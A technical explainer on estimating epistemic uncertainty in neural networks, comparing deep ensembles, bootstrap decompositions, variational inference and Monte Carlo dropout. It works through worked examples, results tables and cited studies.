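In regression, each network outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and the loss for an observed value y is (log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). A larger predicted variance shrinks the second term but raises the first, so overstating the noise increases the loss. The original method also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It helped single networks on images of digits, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

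Members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, and nothing in the training rewards a network for differing from the rest. An older technique called bagging deliberately creates variety by training each member on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement. In N draws from N examples, the chance of missing a given example is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 37% as N grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Networks usually improve with more data, and the random starting weights already supplied enough variety.

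An ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation and storage of one network, although the members can train in parallel. The gains in accuracy shrink quickly as networks are added. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, five networks 19.1% and ten networks 18.7%. Ensembles of five networks remain common.

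### Why different starts give different networks

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) traced the disagreement to the shape of the training loss. If each setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, then training moves downhill from a random point. The map has many valleys of similar depth, and networks that start in different places usually end in different valleys.

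Networks with different weights can still give the same answers, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained three sizes of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from a single training run mostly gave the same predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights ended up with weight vectors almost at right angles, and their predictions differed on many more images.

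Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network by stepping in random directions, by applying dropout, and by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise fitted to the last stage of training. Some variants lay far from the original on the map but gave similar predictions. To test unfamiliar inputs, they showed photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Disagreement, measured by a quantity proportional to mutual information, was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for random steps around one network and 0.034 for the simpler kind of Gaussian noise.

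Disagreement is easy to produce if accuracy doesn't matter. Suppose a network classifies images into ten classes and is right on 90% of them. Changing a tenth of its predictions at random makes it disagree with the original on 10% of images, but lowers its accuracy to about 81%. Variants of a single network lost accuracy in much this way as their disagreement grew, whereas networks trained from new random initializations disagreed more than those variants at the same accuracy.

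Networks trained separately from scratch still do not make independent errors. Two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9, or about 19% of images. The last term covers the images that both get wrong in different ways. Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagree less often than networks with unrelated errors would, so they share more mistakes than chance would produce.

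The starting weights contributed more to the disagreement than the order of the examples did. With both held fixed, two runs on a graphics processor still gave slightly different predictions, while two runs on Google's TPU chips gave identical ones. The members of an ensemble made from such identical copies would never disagree. All the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from randomness in training, which raises the question of how it relates to the uncertainty that remains given the data.

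### Whether an ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior

One answer is that the valleys correspond to different explanations of the data, and that a Bayesian would average over them too. The Bayesian prediction for an input x, given data D, is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

which averages the predictions of all weight settings w in proportion to their posterior probability. An ensemble replaces the integral with an average over M settings.

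Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian and thought this might be an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis in the class is true and concentrates on a single hypothesis as data accumulate. If none of the hypotheses is true, a combination of models may do better.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging. All members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, so they too converge on one explanation as the data grow. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a good Bayesian prediction needs an accurate estimate of the integral over weights, which is possible without faithful samples from the posterior. Two weight settings from the same valley give almost the same p(y | x, w), so a setting from a new valley improves the estimate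 much more than a second one from the same valley. They conclude that ensembles can approximate the Bayesian prediction better than methods that explore one valley thoroughly.

They tested the idea on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough to solve almost exactly with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling a posterior. The predictions of an ensemble of 50 networks came close to that solution, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where they were suitably uncertain. Variational inference, which fitted a simple distribution around a single valley of the loss, made predictions in the gaps that were far too confident. More samples brought the ensemble closer to the Monte Carlo solution but hardly helped the variational method.

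*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the claim more exactly, saying that an ensemble replaces the posterior with an average of spikes, each at a local peak of the posterior. Every spike counts equally, however much probability surrounds its peak, and the training procedure determines which peaks the ensemble reaches. If nine random starts in ten lead to a network that sorts tanks by brightness, the brightness rule will get about 90% of the ensemble's weight, whatever its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov's experiment shows that the approximation can be good with 50 members on a small problem, but not that five members are enough for a large one.

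### How much comes from the data and how much from training

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) ask how much a model's predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample of data. They compare this with how much the predictions change with the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run. Their approach doesn't use a posterior.

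They start with a result about mutual information between the label and the parameters under an exact posterior. For two classes and a large number n of training examples, it is approximately

v / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the predicted probability across repeated samples of data. Since v shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so does the mutual information. The denominator means that the same variance counts for more where the outcome is nearly certain. At p = 0.95 it counts about five times as much as at p = 0.5.

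The formula suggests a way to estimate mutual information by imitating new samples of data, a technique statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Give every training example a random weight, so that some count for more than others.
2. Train the model on the weighted data.
3. Repeat this B times, with new weights each time.
4. Compute the mutual information from the B predictions, as for an ensemble.

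Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of this estimate to the exact value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They give the training examples weights that are almost never zero, so each network still trains on the whole training set, unlike in bagging.

A network trained this way depends on both the weighted data and the seed, so the bootstrap estimate splits into two parts. The seed part is the mutual information of several networks trained on the same weighted data with different seeds, averaged over many weightings. The data part is how far the networks differ between weightings after they are averaged within each weighting, which removes most of the effect of the seeds. A deep ensemble measures almost the same thing as the seed part, except that its members train on the original data.

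Measuring both parts requires training many networks. For three of their four tasks, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 weighted datasets, plus 25 on the original data. For ImageNet they used ten of each. They reported the ratio of the data part to the seed part, estimated by fitting a line across the test inputs. The third column shows the shares this ratio would imply if it held everywhere.

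| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Implied share of seeds | Ensemble's estimate ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 90% | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 77% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 60% | 0.84 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 73% | 0.88 |

In every task, the seed part of the epistemic uncertainty was larger than the data part, and the ensemble's estimate tracked the seed part with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture this larger part. The data part mattered most for skin lesions, the task with the fewest examples (900 images). Jain and Bates also trained only a small network on top of fixed image features for that task, which may have contributed to the difference.

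The curve-fitting experiment of Jiménez and colleagues gave the opposite result. With 100 training points, the ensemble captured only about a sixth of the variance. The tasks and measures differ, but so does the meaning of "different data". Jiménez and colleagues drew new training sets from the source, while the bootstrap reweights existing examples. Reweighting the photographs of Soviet tanks in sun and US tanks under cloud never adds a US tank in sun.

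The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The model must be well specified, meaning some setting of its parameters generates the data exactly. This is realizability again, and without it the bootstrap fits can all agree on a wrong rule. The data must also single out one parameter setting, and each fit must find the best setting for its weighted data.

Under those assumptions, every run would find the same solution, so the seed would make no difference and all the uncertainty would come from the data. In real networks, seeds account for most of the uncertainty, a sign that these networks are far from the setting of the proof. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and a uniquely determined solution are doubtful for deep networks. Their experiments are good evidence about what an ensemble's disagreement consists of, but the theorem gives only weak support for treating that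 disagreement as Bayesian uncertainty.

Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty in predictions more than additional data would. A larger ensemble averages out random differences between training runs, but it can't resolve an ambiguity like the one in the tank photographs.

### What disagreement adds to a better single model

A single large network also makes fewer errors than a small one. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that such a network lacks. They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and formed ensembles by training five copies of each of another 13 architectures.

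Abe and colleagues measured uncertainty by 1 − Σ p(y)², which is zero when one class has all the probability. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance among their predictions. They tested whether this variance, a measure of disagreement, is higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones when the individual members are equally unsure. The shifted images were newly collected, differently sourced or artificially corrupted. At any given level of individual uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant. Disagreement rose on shifted data, but only along with the members' own uncertainty.

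All the shifted collections contained the same classes as the training data, so this result is weak evidence about inputs of an unknown class. It does weaken the view that disagreement measures only ignorance. For comparison, when Abe and colleagues computed an exact Bayesian posterior for a simpler model, the variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they controlled for noise.

Disagreement measures the benefit of averaging. For the Brier score, the variance among the members equals their average loss minus the ensemble's loss, for every input and every possible label. Suppose four networks give "Soviet" the probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Whichever label is correct, two of them have a loss of 1.9602 and two a loss of 0.0002, for an average of 0.9802. The ensemble predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.5. Averaging reduces the loss by 0.4802, which is the members' variance summed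 over the two classes.

A single larger network improved predictions on much the same images as an ensemble did. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same average Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the new test set. With a different base network, the correlations were 0.62 on ordinary images and 0.61 on shifted ones. In both cases, the improvements were about as similar as those of two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching performance.

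The same held for robustness. Across many single networks, error on shifted images plotted against error on ordinary images forms a nearly straight line, and ensembles fell on that line too. They made fewer errors on shifted images than their members did, but no fewer than a single network with the same error on ordinary images.

Ensembles still have practical advantages. Abe and colleagues note that ensembling reliably improves almost any network, while building a single network that matches a given ensemble is not always easy. For the same number of parameters or amount of computation, either may perform better. Ensembles also provide a disagreement score, which a single ordinary network can't. But someone who can train a better single network and abstain when its predictions have high entropy may lose little by not using an ensemble, particularly since entropy often catches errors better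 than disagreement does.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

If a wider network improves on the same images as an ensemble, it may be doing something similar inside. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) proposes this as an explanation for the troubling tendency of ensemble members to disagree less as the networks grow.

The argument begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles, each averaging the predictions of M networks. As M grows, every sub-ensemble's prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce, so the disagreement between sub-ensembles falls toward zero. For example, if half of all trained networks give "Soviet" a probability of 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01, the variance between single networks is 0.24, and the variance between averages of 16 networks is 0.24/16, or 0.015.

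The individual networks disagree as much as before. Their mutual information splits exactly into a part between sub-ensembles and a part within them, and as M grows, all of it moves into the second part. Comparing only the sub-ensembles' averages therefore reveals almost no epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he regrouped them from 24 groups of one into two groups of twelve, the mutual information between groups on pictures of house numbers fell sharply. The groups' disagreement also became slightly less useful for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

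Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is an implicit ensemble. Each layer sums over many units, and image networks often average signals from different parts of a picture, so the final output may already average over many partly independent sub-networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and most of the disagreement would be between sub-networks within each member, where comparing the members' outputs would not reveal it.

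To test whether disagreement shrinks with width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and widened their hidden layers by factors of up to 128. He compared mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were absent from the training data. The last column of the table shows how often a random picture of clothing had higher mutual information than a random digit.

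| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Clothing scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Mutual information on clothing fell by half, although the wider networks had learned no more about clothes. The ranking of pictures still improved a little, because the scores for digits fell even faster. The main danger for abstention here is that a threshold chosen for the narrow networks would probably let through much more clothing if someone kept it for the wide ones. Widening can also worsen the ranking. Kirsch cites an earlier study by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detecting foreign images.

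The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Kirsch tried to recover the hidden ensemble from a single network of width 64. He trained ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of the network's weights and removing the rest, so that every masked network stayed accurate and the masks differed as much as possible. The ten sub-networks had a mutual information of 0.086 on clothing, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the training rewarded differences between masks, so it may have created some of this disagreement. The sub-networks were also slightly worse at separating clothing from digits, at 82.7% against 84.8%.

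For large pretrained image models, Kirsch skipped the masks and removed the step that averages over the picture, which gave a separate prediction for each region. Disagreement between regions sometimes predicted errors better than the original model's entropy did, but the results varied with the architecture and with how well the model's confidence had been adjusted beforehand. Kirsch says that none of this proves that implicit ensembling is the cause. Whatever the cause, low disagreement among large networks doesn't necessarily mean that they know more.

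### When members share a mistake

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) compared the errors of each pair of networks in an ensemble. They counted the test images on which both networks gave the same wrong label ("wrong agreement") and those on which they gave different wrong labels ("wrong disagreement"). For a picture of a dog, "cat" and "cat" would be wrong agreement, and "cat" and "horse" would be wrong disagreement.

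The networks were trained on halves of CIFAR-10. In some ensembles, all the networks came from a single valley of the loss landscape, so the loss stayed low along the straight line between any two of them. In others, the networks started from different random initializations and ended in different valleys.

| Architecture | Members from | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels | Ensemble accuracy |
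|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | one valley | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet | different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| VGG | one valley | 19.6% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG | different starts | 11.2% | 7.6% | 78.0% |
| Fully connected | one valley | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected | different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |

For the two convolutional architectures (ResNet and VGG), using different starting points nearly halved how often two networks agreed on a wrong label, which supports the loss-landscape account. But two ResNets from different starting points were still both wrong on 18.6% of the images, and they chose the same wrong label in 56% of those cases. Random guesses among the nine wrong labels would match only 11% of the time. Some images evidently look like a particular wrong class to any network of this kind.

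An ensemble can't be unanimously wrong more often than its average pair is, so 10.5% is an upper limit for ResNets like these, and more members would lower the figure. These classifiers were fairly weak and were trained on only half the training data, so the percentages don't carry over to stronger networks, but the reason for such errors probably does. For example, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, its members agreed most about the letter "I", because it looks like a 1.

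A spurious correlation makes shared errors systematic. In the tank photographs, weather predicts tank type perfectly, whatever the random start, data order or bootstrap weighting. Members will disagree about a US tank in sun only if some learn the brightness rule and others learn the tank-type rule. If a share q of random starts leads to the brightness rule, all M members learn it with probability qᴹ. For q = 0.9, this happens to 59% of five-member ensembles and 12% of twenty-member ones. For q = 0.99, the figures are 95% and 82%. If every start leads to the brightness rule, adding members will not help.

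Neither Hepburn and colleagues nor Abe and colleagues planted correlations of this kind in their data, so their figures give no estimate of q. The value of q will depend on how much easier one rule is to learn than the other. The closer q is to 1, the weaker an ensemble's agreement is as evidence that the data determine the answer.

### Attempts to force members apart

If random starts do not make the members differ enough, the oldest way to add variety is to change the training data. But bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the data, made the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues perform worse. It also wouldn't help with the tanks, since any subset of the photographs contains the same correlation.

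Mixing architectures gives the members different inductive biases. Abe and colleagues grouped their networks by accuracy and formed ensembles of four at random within each group, so that members had similar accuracy but often different architectures. These ensembles were no more robust to shifted data than a single network with the same error on unshifted images.

Other methods change the training. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey includes anchored ensembles, in which a penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior. This brings the ensemble closer to a sample from the posterior. Repulsive methods penalise members for being too similar, and *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) presents the theoretical case for them. Such penalties attract the most interest for low-compute ensembles whose members share most of their weights, because these have the least variety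 to begin with. In BatchEnsemble, for example, members differ only by small multiplicative changes to a shared set of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding that such members compute nearly identical functions and detect foreign inputs poorly.

What a penalty for similarity can achieve depends on the inputs it is applied to. On the training photographs, the tank-type rule and the brightness rule give the same answers, so pushing the members' predictions apart there would only make some of them wrong. The penalty would have to apply to photographs where the rules disagree, such as one of a US tank in sun. These would not need labels, but someone would have to think of collecting them. Pushing members apart on arbitrary new inputs avoids that problem but leads to more abstentions, because many different rules fit the training data.

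## Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference

The members of a deep ensemble disagree because chance sent their training in different directions. In a Bayesian network the disagreement has a firmer basis. Each member is a draw from the posterior, so the spread reflects what the prior and the data together leave open. For weights w and training data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

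The prior p(w) describes which weights were plausible before training, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the training labels under a network with those weights. Both are easy to calculate for any single setting of w. The denominator, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, is hard to calculate because it averages the likelihood over every possible setting. Trying ten values for each weight in a network of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and real networks have millions of weights. The integral can't be solved with a formula either, because the network's output depends on the weights in too complicated a way.

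### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the impossible integral with an optimisation problem. It starts from a family of simple distributions q(w), each described by adjustable parameters φ, and looks for the member of that family closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which is zero only when the two are identical. This divergence contains the unknown posterior, but substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

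log p(D) = ELBO(φ) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)),

where

ELBO(φ) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The value of log p(D) is unknown, but it does not depend on φ, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed log p(D), the log of the "evidence", and is therefore called the evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards weights that fit the data, and its second penalises differences between q and the prior.

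The standard example of variational inference in neural networks is Bayes by Backprop, which *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced. It gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats the weights as independent, which is called the mean-field assumption.

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for every weight.
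2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) so that it stays positive.
3. Compute log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), an estimate of the negative ELBO from one draw.
4. Move μ and ρ a small step in the direction that lowers this number. Ordinary backpropagation supplies most of the gradient.

After training, each draw of the weights is a new ensemble member, so one network yields as many members as the user wants with twice the usual number of parameters. Blundell and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of ordinary dropout on handwritten digits. The introductory textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still teaches it, along with their prior, a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian.

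The members all come from one region of weight space, though, partly because of the KL divergence. For example, a tank classifier might depend on a single weight, with values near +5 producing the tank-type rule and values near −5 the brightness rule. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks at those values, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that covers only one peak has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. A Gaussian with the posterior's own mean and variance reaches both peaks but has a divergence of about 3.7, because it puts much of its probability in the empty space between them. The optimiser therefore settles on one peak, and every draw gives a US tank in sun the same label. Gillis and Trappenberg say variational networks systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they are confined to one peak in this way.

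### Leaving dropout switched on

Monte Carlo dropout is cheaper still, since it works with networks that people have already trained. During training, dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, and makes a new random choice for every example. Normally users turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

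1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
2. For a new input, run the network T times, switching off a fresh random set of units each time.
3. Use the mean of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Use their spread as the epistemic uncertainty. In regression, add the noise variance to get the total.

The T passes can run in parallel, and training does not change. Gal and Ghahramani had abstention in mind as one use. For example, a post office's network could sort letters by zip code and pass the uncertain ones to a person.

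The argument that dropout is variational inference starts from an unusual choice of q. Under this q, each column of a weight matrix is all zeros with probability equal to the dropout rate, and is otherwise a learned column. Drawing from q is the same as switching off random units, so a training step with dropout estimates the first term of the ELBO from one draw, as Bayes by Backprop does. The second term, the divergence from a Gaussian prior, is approximately weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. On this reading, anyone who trained a network with dropout was already maximising an ELBO and approximating the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers.

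Interpreting dropout as variational inference requires applying dropout before every layer of weights. The weight decay must also match the prior and the noise level, which means it must shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows. Keeping it constant in effect strengthens the prior with every new example.

A more basic problem is that the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and a posterior with a smooth density is infinite, because the dropout distribution puts positive probability on exact values such as zero, while the posterior gives any exact value a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation avoids this by replacing the exact values with very narrow Gaussians, but the bound becomes looser as the Gaussians get narrower. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), a critique that Ghahramani himself later co-wrote, concludes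 that the variational objective is ill-defined for this reason. The T passes can still produce a useful number, but its usefulness has to be established by testing because the Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee it.

### A spread that does not shrink

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but the spread of dropout predictions need not if the dropout rate is fixed. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states as a lemma that copying every training example a thousand times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights, and copying the data does not change the average. An agent that relies on dropout therefore estimates the same uncertainty from one observation as from a thousand identical ones.

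Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes constant weight decay, which Gal and Ghahramani's derivation rules out. But the problem survives when the weight decay shrinks as it should. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, solves the case of linear regression, with formulas for both the exact posterior and the best dropout approximation to it. Take a model that adds up ten weights and some noise of variance 1. Each weight has a standard normal prior, and the observed outputs average 1. The formulas give these standard deviations for the predicted sum:

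| Training examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.282 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.287 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.287 |

With plenty of data, each learned weight settles at about 0.18. Each pass keeps five of the ten on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58, so the output has a standard deviation of about 0.29. More data make the estimate of the weight more precise but don't affect the coin flips.

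Suppose the model should abstain whenever the spread exceeds 0.1. Under the exact posterior, it starts answering after 100 examples. With dropout, it never answers, and raising the threshold to 0.3 would make it answer after ten examples, when it has still learned little.

The spread can also rank inputs incorrectly, which is a more serious fault than its fixed overall level. For example, suppose the model has an eleventh weight that counts only when a certain switch is on, and the switch is off in every training example. The training data then contain no information about this weight. When the switch is on for the first time, the exact posterior's spread jumps to slightly more than 1, but the dropout network's spread stays at 0.29, because weight decay has set the eleventh weight to zero and dropping a zero changes nothing. A KWIK learner would return ⊥ on this kind of input.

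### Tuning the dropout rate

Gal replies that the dropout rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", because the network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which also have to fit the data. The rate should instead fall towards zero as data accumulate, and *Deep Insights* proves that the best rate for linear regression does so in the limit.

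One way to find the dropout rate is to train networks at several rates and compare them on held-out data, but this is slow for large networks and impractical for an agent whose data keep growing. Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. Switching a unit fully on or off gives no usable gradient, so they multiply its output by a number that varies smoothly with the rate and is usually close to 0 or 1. They also restore the entropy of the on/off choice, a term of the ELBO that can be omitted when the rate is fixed. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers, while the data pull it towards zero with a strength that increases as they accumulate.

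Applying the same objective to the ten-weight model makes the spread shrink as examples are added, as it should, but too quickly. With ten examples, the best dropout rate is 0.46 and the spread is 0.265. With 1,000 examples, the rate falls to 0.006 and the spread to 0.025, close to the exact 0.032. With 100,000 examples, the best rate is about 10⁻²¹⁷, so the dropout network is practically certain, while the exact posterior still has a spread of 0.003.

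The dropout rate fell much more slowly in the real networks that Gal and colleagues trained. They fitted networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to points scattered around the line y = 2x + 8. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic spread shrank too. The spread can therefore respond to data, contrary to the objection that it can't. But the experiment included no exact posterior for comparison, so it doesn't show that the spread has the right size. Osband and colleagues similarly point out that the method comes with no guarantee of how fast the error shrinks.

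The ELBO is also an unreliable guide to the best dropout rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, networks with a higher ELBO gave better probabilities on test data. When Gal repeated it with a different assumed noise level, the ELBO was highest at a dropout rate of 0.5, but the network did better on test data without dropout. One explanation he suggests is that the entropy term dominates when the network has too little data for its size.

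### Certainty between two certainties

A model trained on a plant's energy use in winter and summer, but not in spring, should have low uncertainty on cold and hot days and high uncertainty on mild ones. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that in networks with one hidden layer, neither Monte Carlo dropout, whatever its rate, nor mean-field Gaussians can always express this pattern of uncertainty.

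For dropout, the theorem states that the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, provided the network uses the common ReLU units, max(0, a), and dropout spares the inputs themselves. On a straight line between two inputs, the variance can then never exceed the larger of the two values at the ends. The proof is short. The output is a bias plus the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by its output weight. The first layer is not random, and the output weights vary independently, so

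Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each squared term is flat on one side and curves upward on the other, which makes it convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

The mean-field theorem is weaker and covers only certain line segments, such as those through the origin. At any point on such a segment that is closer to the origin than both ends, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in both clusters, the upper bound at that point is about 0.14 for mean-field inference and 0.1 for dropout.

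This happens because the approximation treats the weights as independent. Let f(x) = b + w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, −x) be a network with two hidden units, trained only on data at x = −1 and x = 1. The data determine b + w₂ and b + w₁ but not b itself, because lower weights can offset a higher b. In the exact posterior, b and the weights vary together so that their changes cancel at x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 0 the prediction is b alone, so it remains uncertain. If b and the weights are independent, the variance at x = 1 is Var[b] + Var[w₁]. This can be small only if Var[b], which is the variance at x = 0, is also small.

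Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior has the uncertainty that mean-field inference and dropout miss. On data in two clusters, they compared both approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, and with a Gaussian process that describes the same network at infinite width. These two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with markedly more uncertainty between the clusters than at the data. Both approximations were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

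If a variance threshold lets a one-hidden-layer dropout network answer in both clusters, the network will also answer everywhere on the lines between them. The plant's model would therefore forecast every mild day instead of abstaining. The theorem does not cap the variance outside the clusters, and in Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration on atmospheric CO₂ records, the network's predictions were uncertain when it extrapolated far beyond its data. The theorem also does not directly cover the US tank in sun, which combines features of the two training groups and need not lie between them.

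### Deeper networks

The impossibility result does not extend to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, for either method, some such network can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired. The construction for Gaussian weights uses two units in the second hidden layer. One represents the desired mean, and the other represents the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds variance without changing the mean.

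However, training does not find these solutions. Foong and colleagues compared the approximate standard deviation with that of the infinitely wide network at several depths. Between the clusters it was often ten times too small, and adding depth did not help. When they started some deep networks from weights that already gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, maximising the ELBO removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

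Their most practical test used each model's uncertainty to select its training labels, on a dataset of 11,934 ship propulsion records with 14 input features. Each model started with five labelled records and received 50 more labels, one at a time, each for the record whose prediction was most uncertain. The table gives the error on test data with labels chosen by uncertainty, then at random. Always predicting the average would give an error near 1.

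| Hidden layers | Infinite-width reference | Mean-field | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With exact inference, labelling the points where the model was most uncertain cut the error by a factor of three or more. With one hidden layer, both approximations performed far worse under this policy than when points were selected at random. For the mean-field network, the policy never selected points from the clusters closest to the centre of the data and selected too many from those at the edge. Deeper networks avoided most of this loss in performance but gained little or nothing from selecting points by uncertainty.

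In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted wavy curves to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with sampled weights both became less certain in the gap. The predictions of a dropout network with two hidden layers had nearly the same spread everywhere, and sometimes a smaller spread where there was no data. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts largely restored the missing uncertainty, because the networks differed most in the gap, but this requires training several networks, as an ensemble does. The networks were small and the dropout rate was fixed at 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright.

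### How the two methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey ranks both methods below deep ensembles. It reports that Bayesian networks have "consistently underperformed" ensembles in benchmarks despite their stronger theoretical basis, and that variational training adds considerable computation. It criticises Monte Carlo dropout because the sub-networks are too similar and because one setting, the dropout rate, controls both how strongly the network is regularised and how uncertain it appears. The survey still describes dropout as a widely used baseline and a reasonable choice when computing power is limited.

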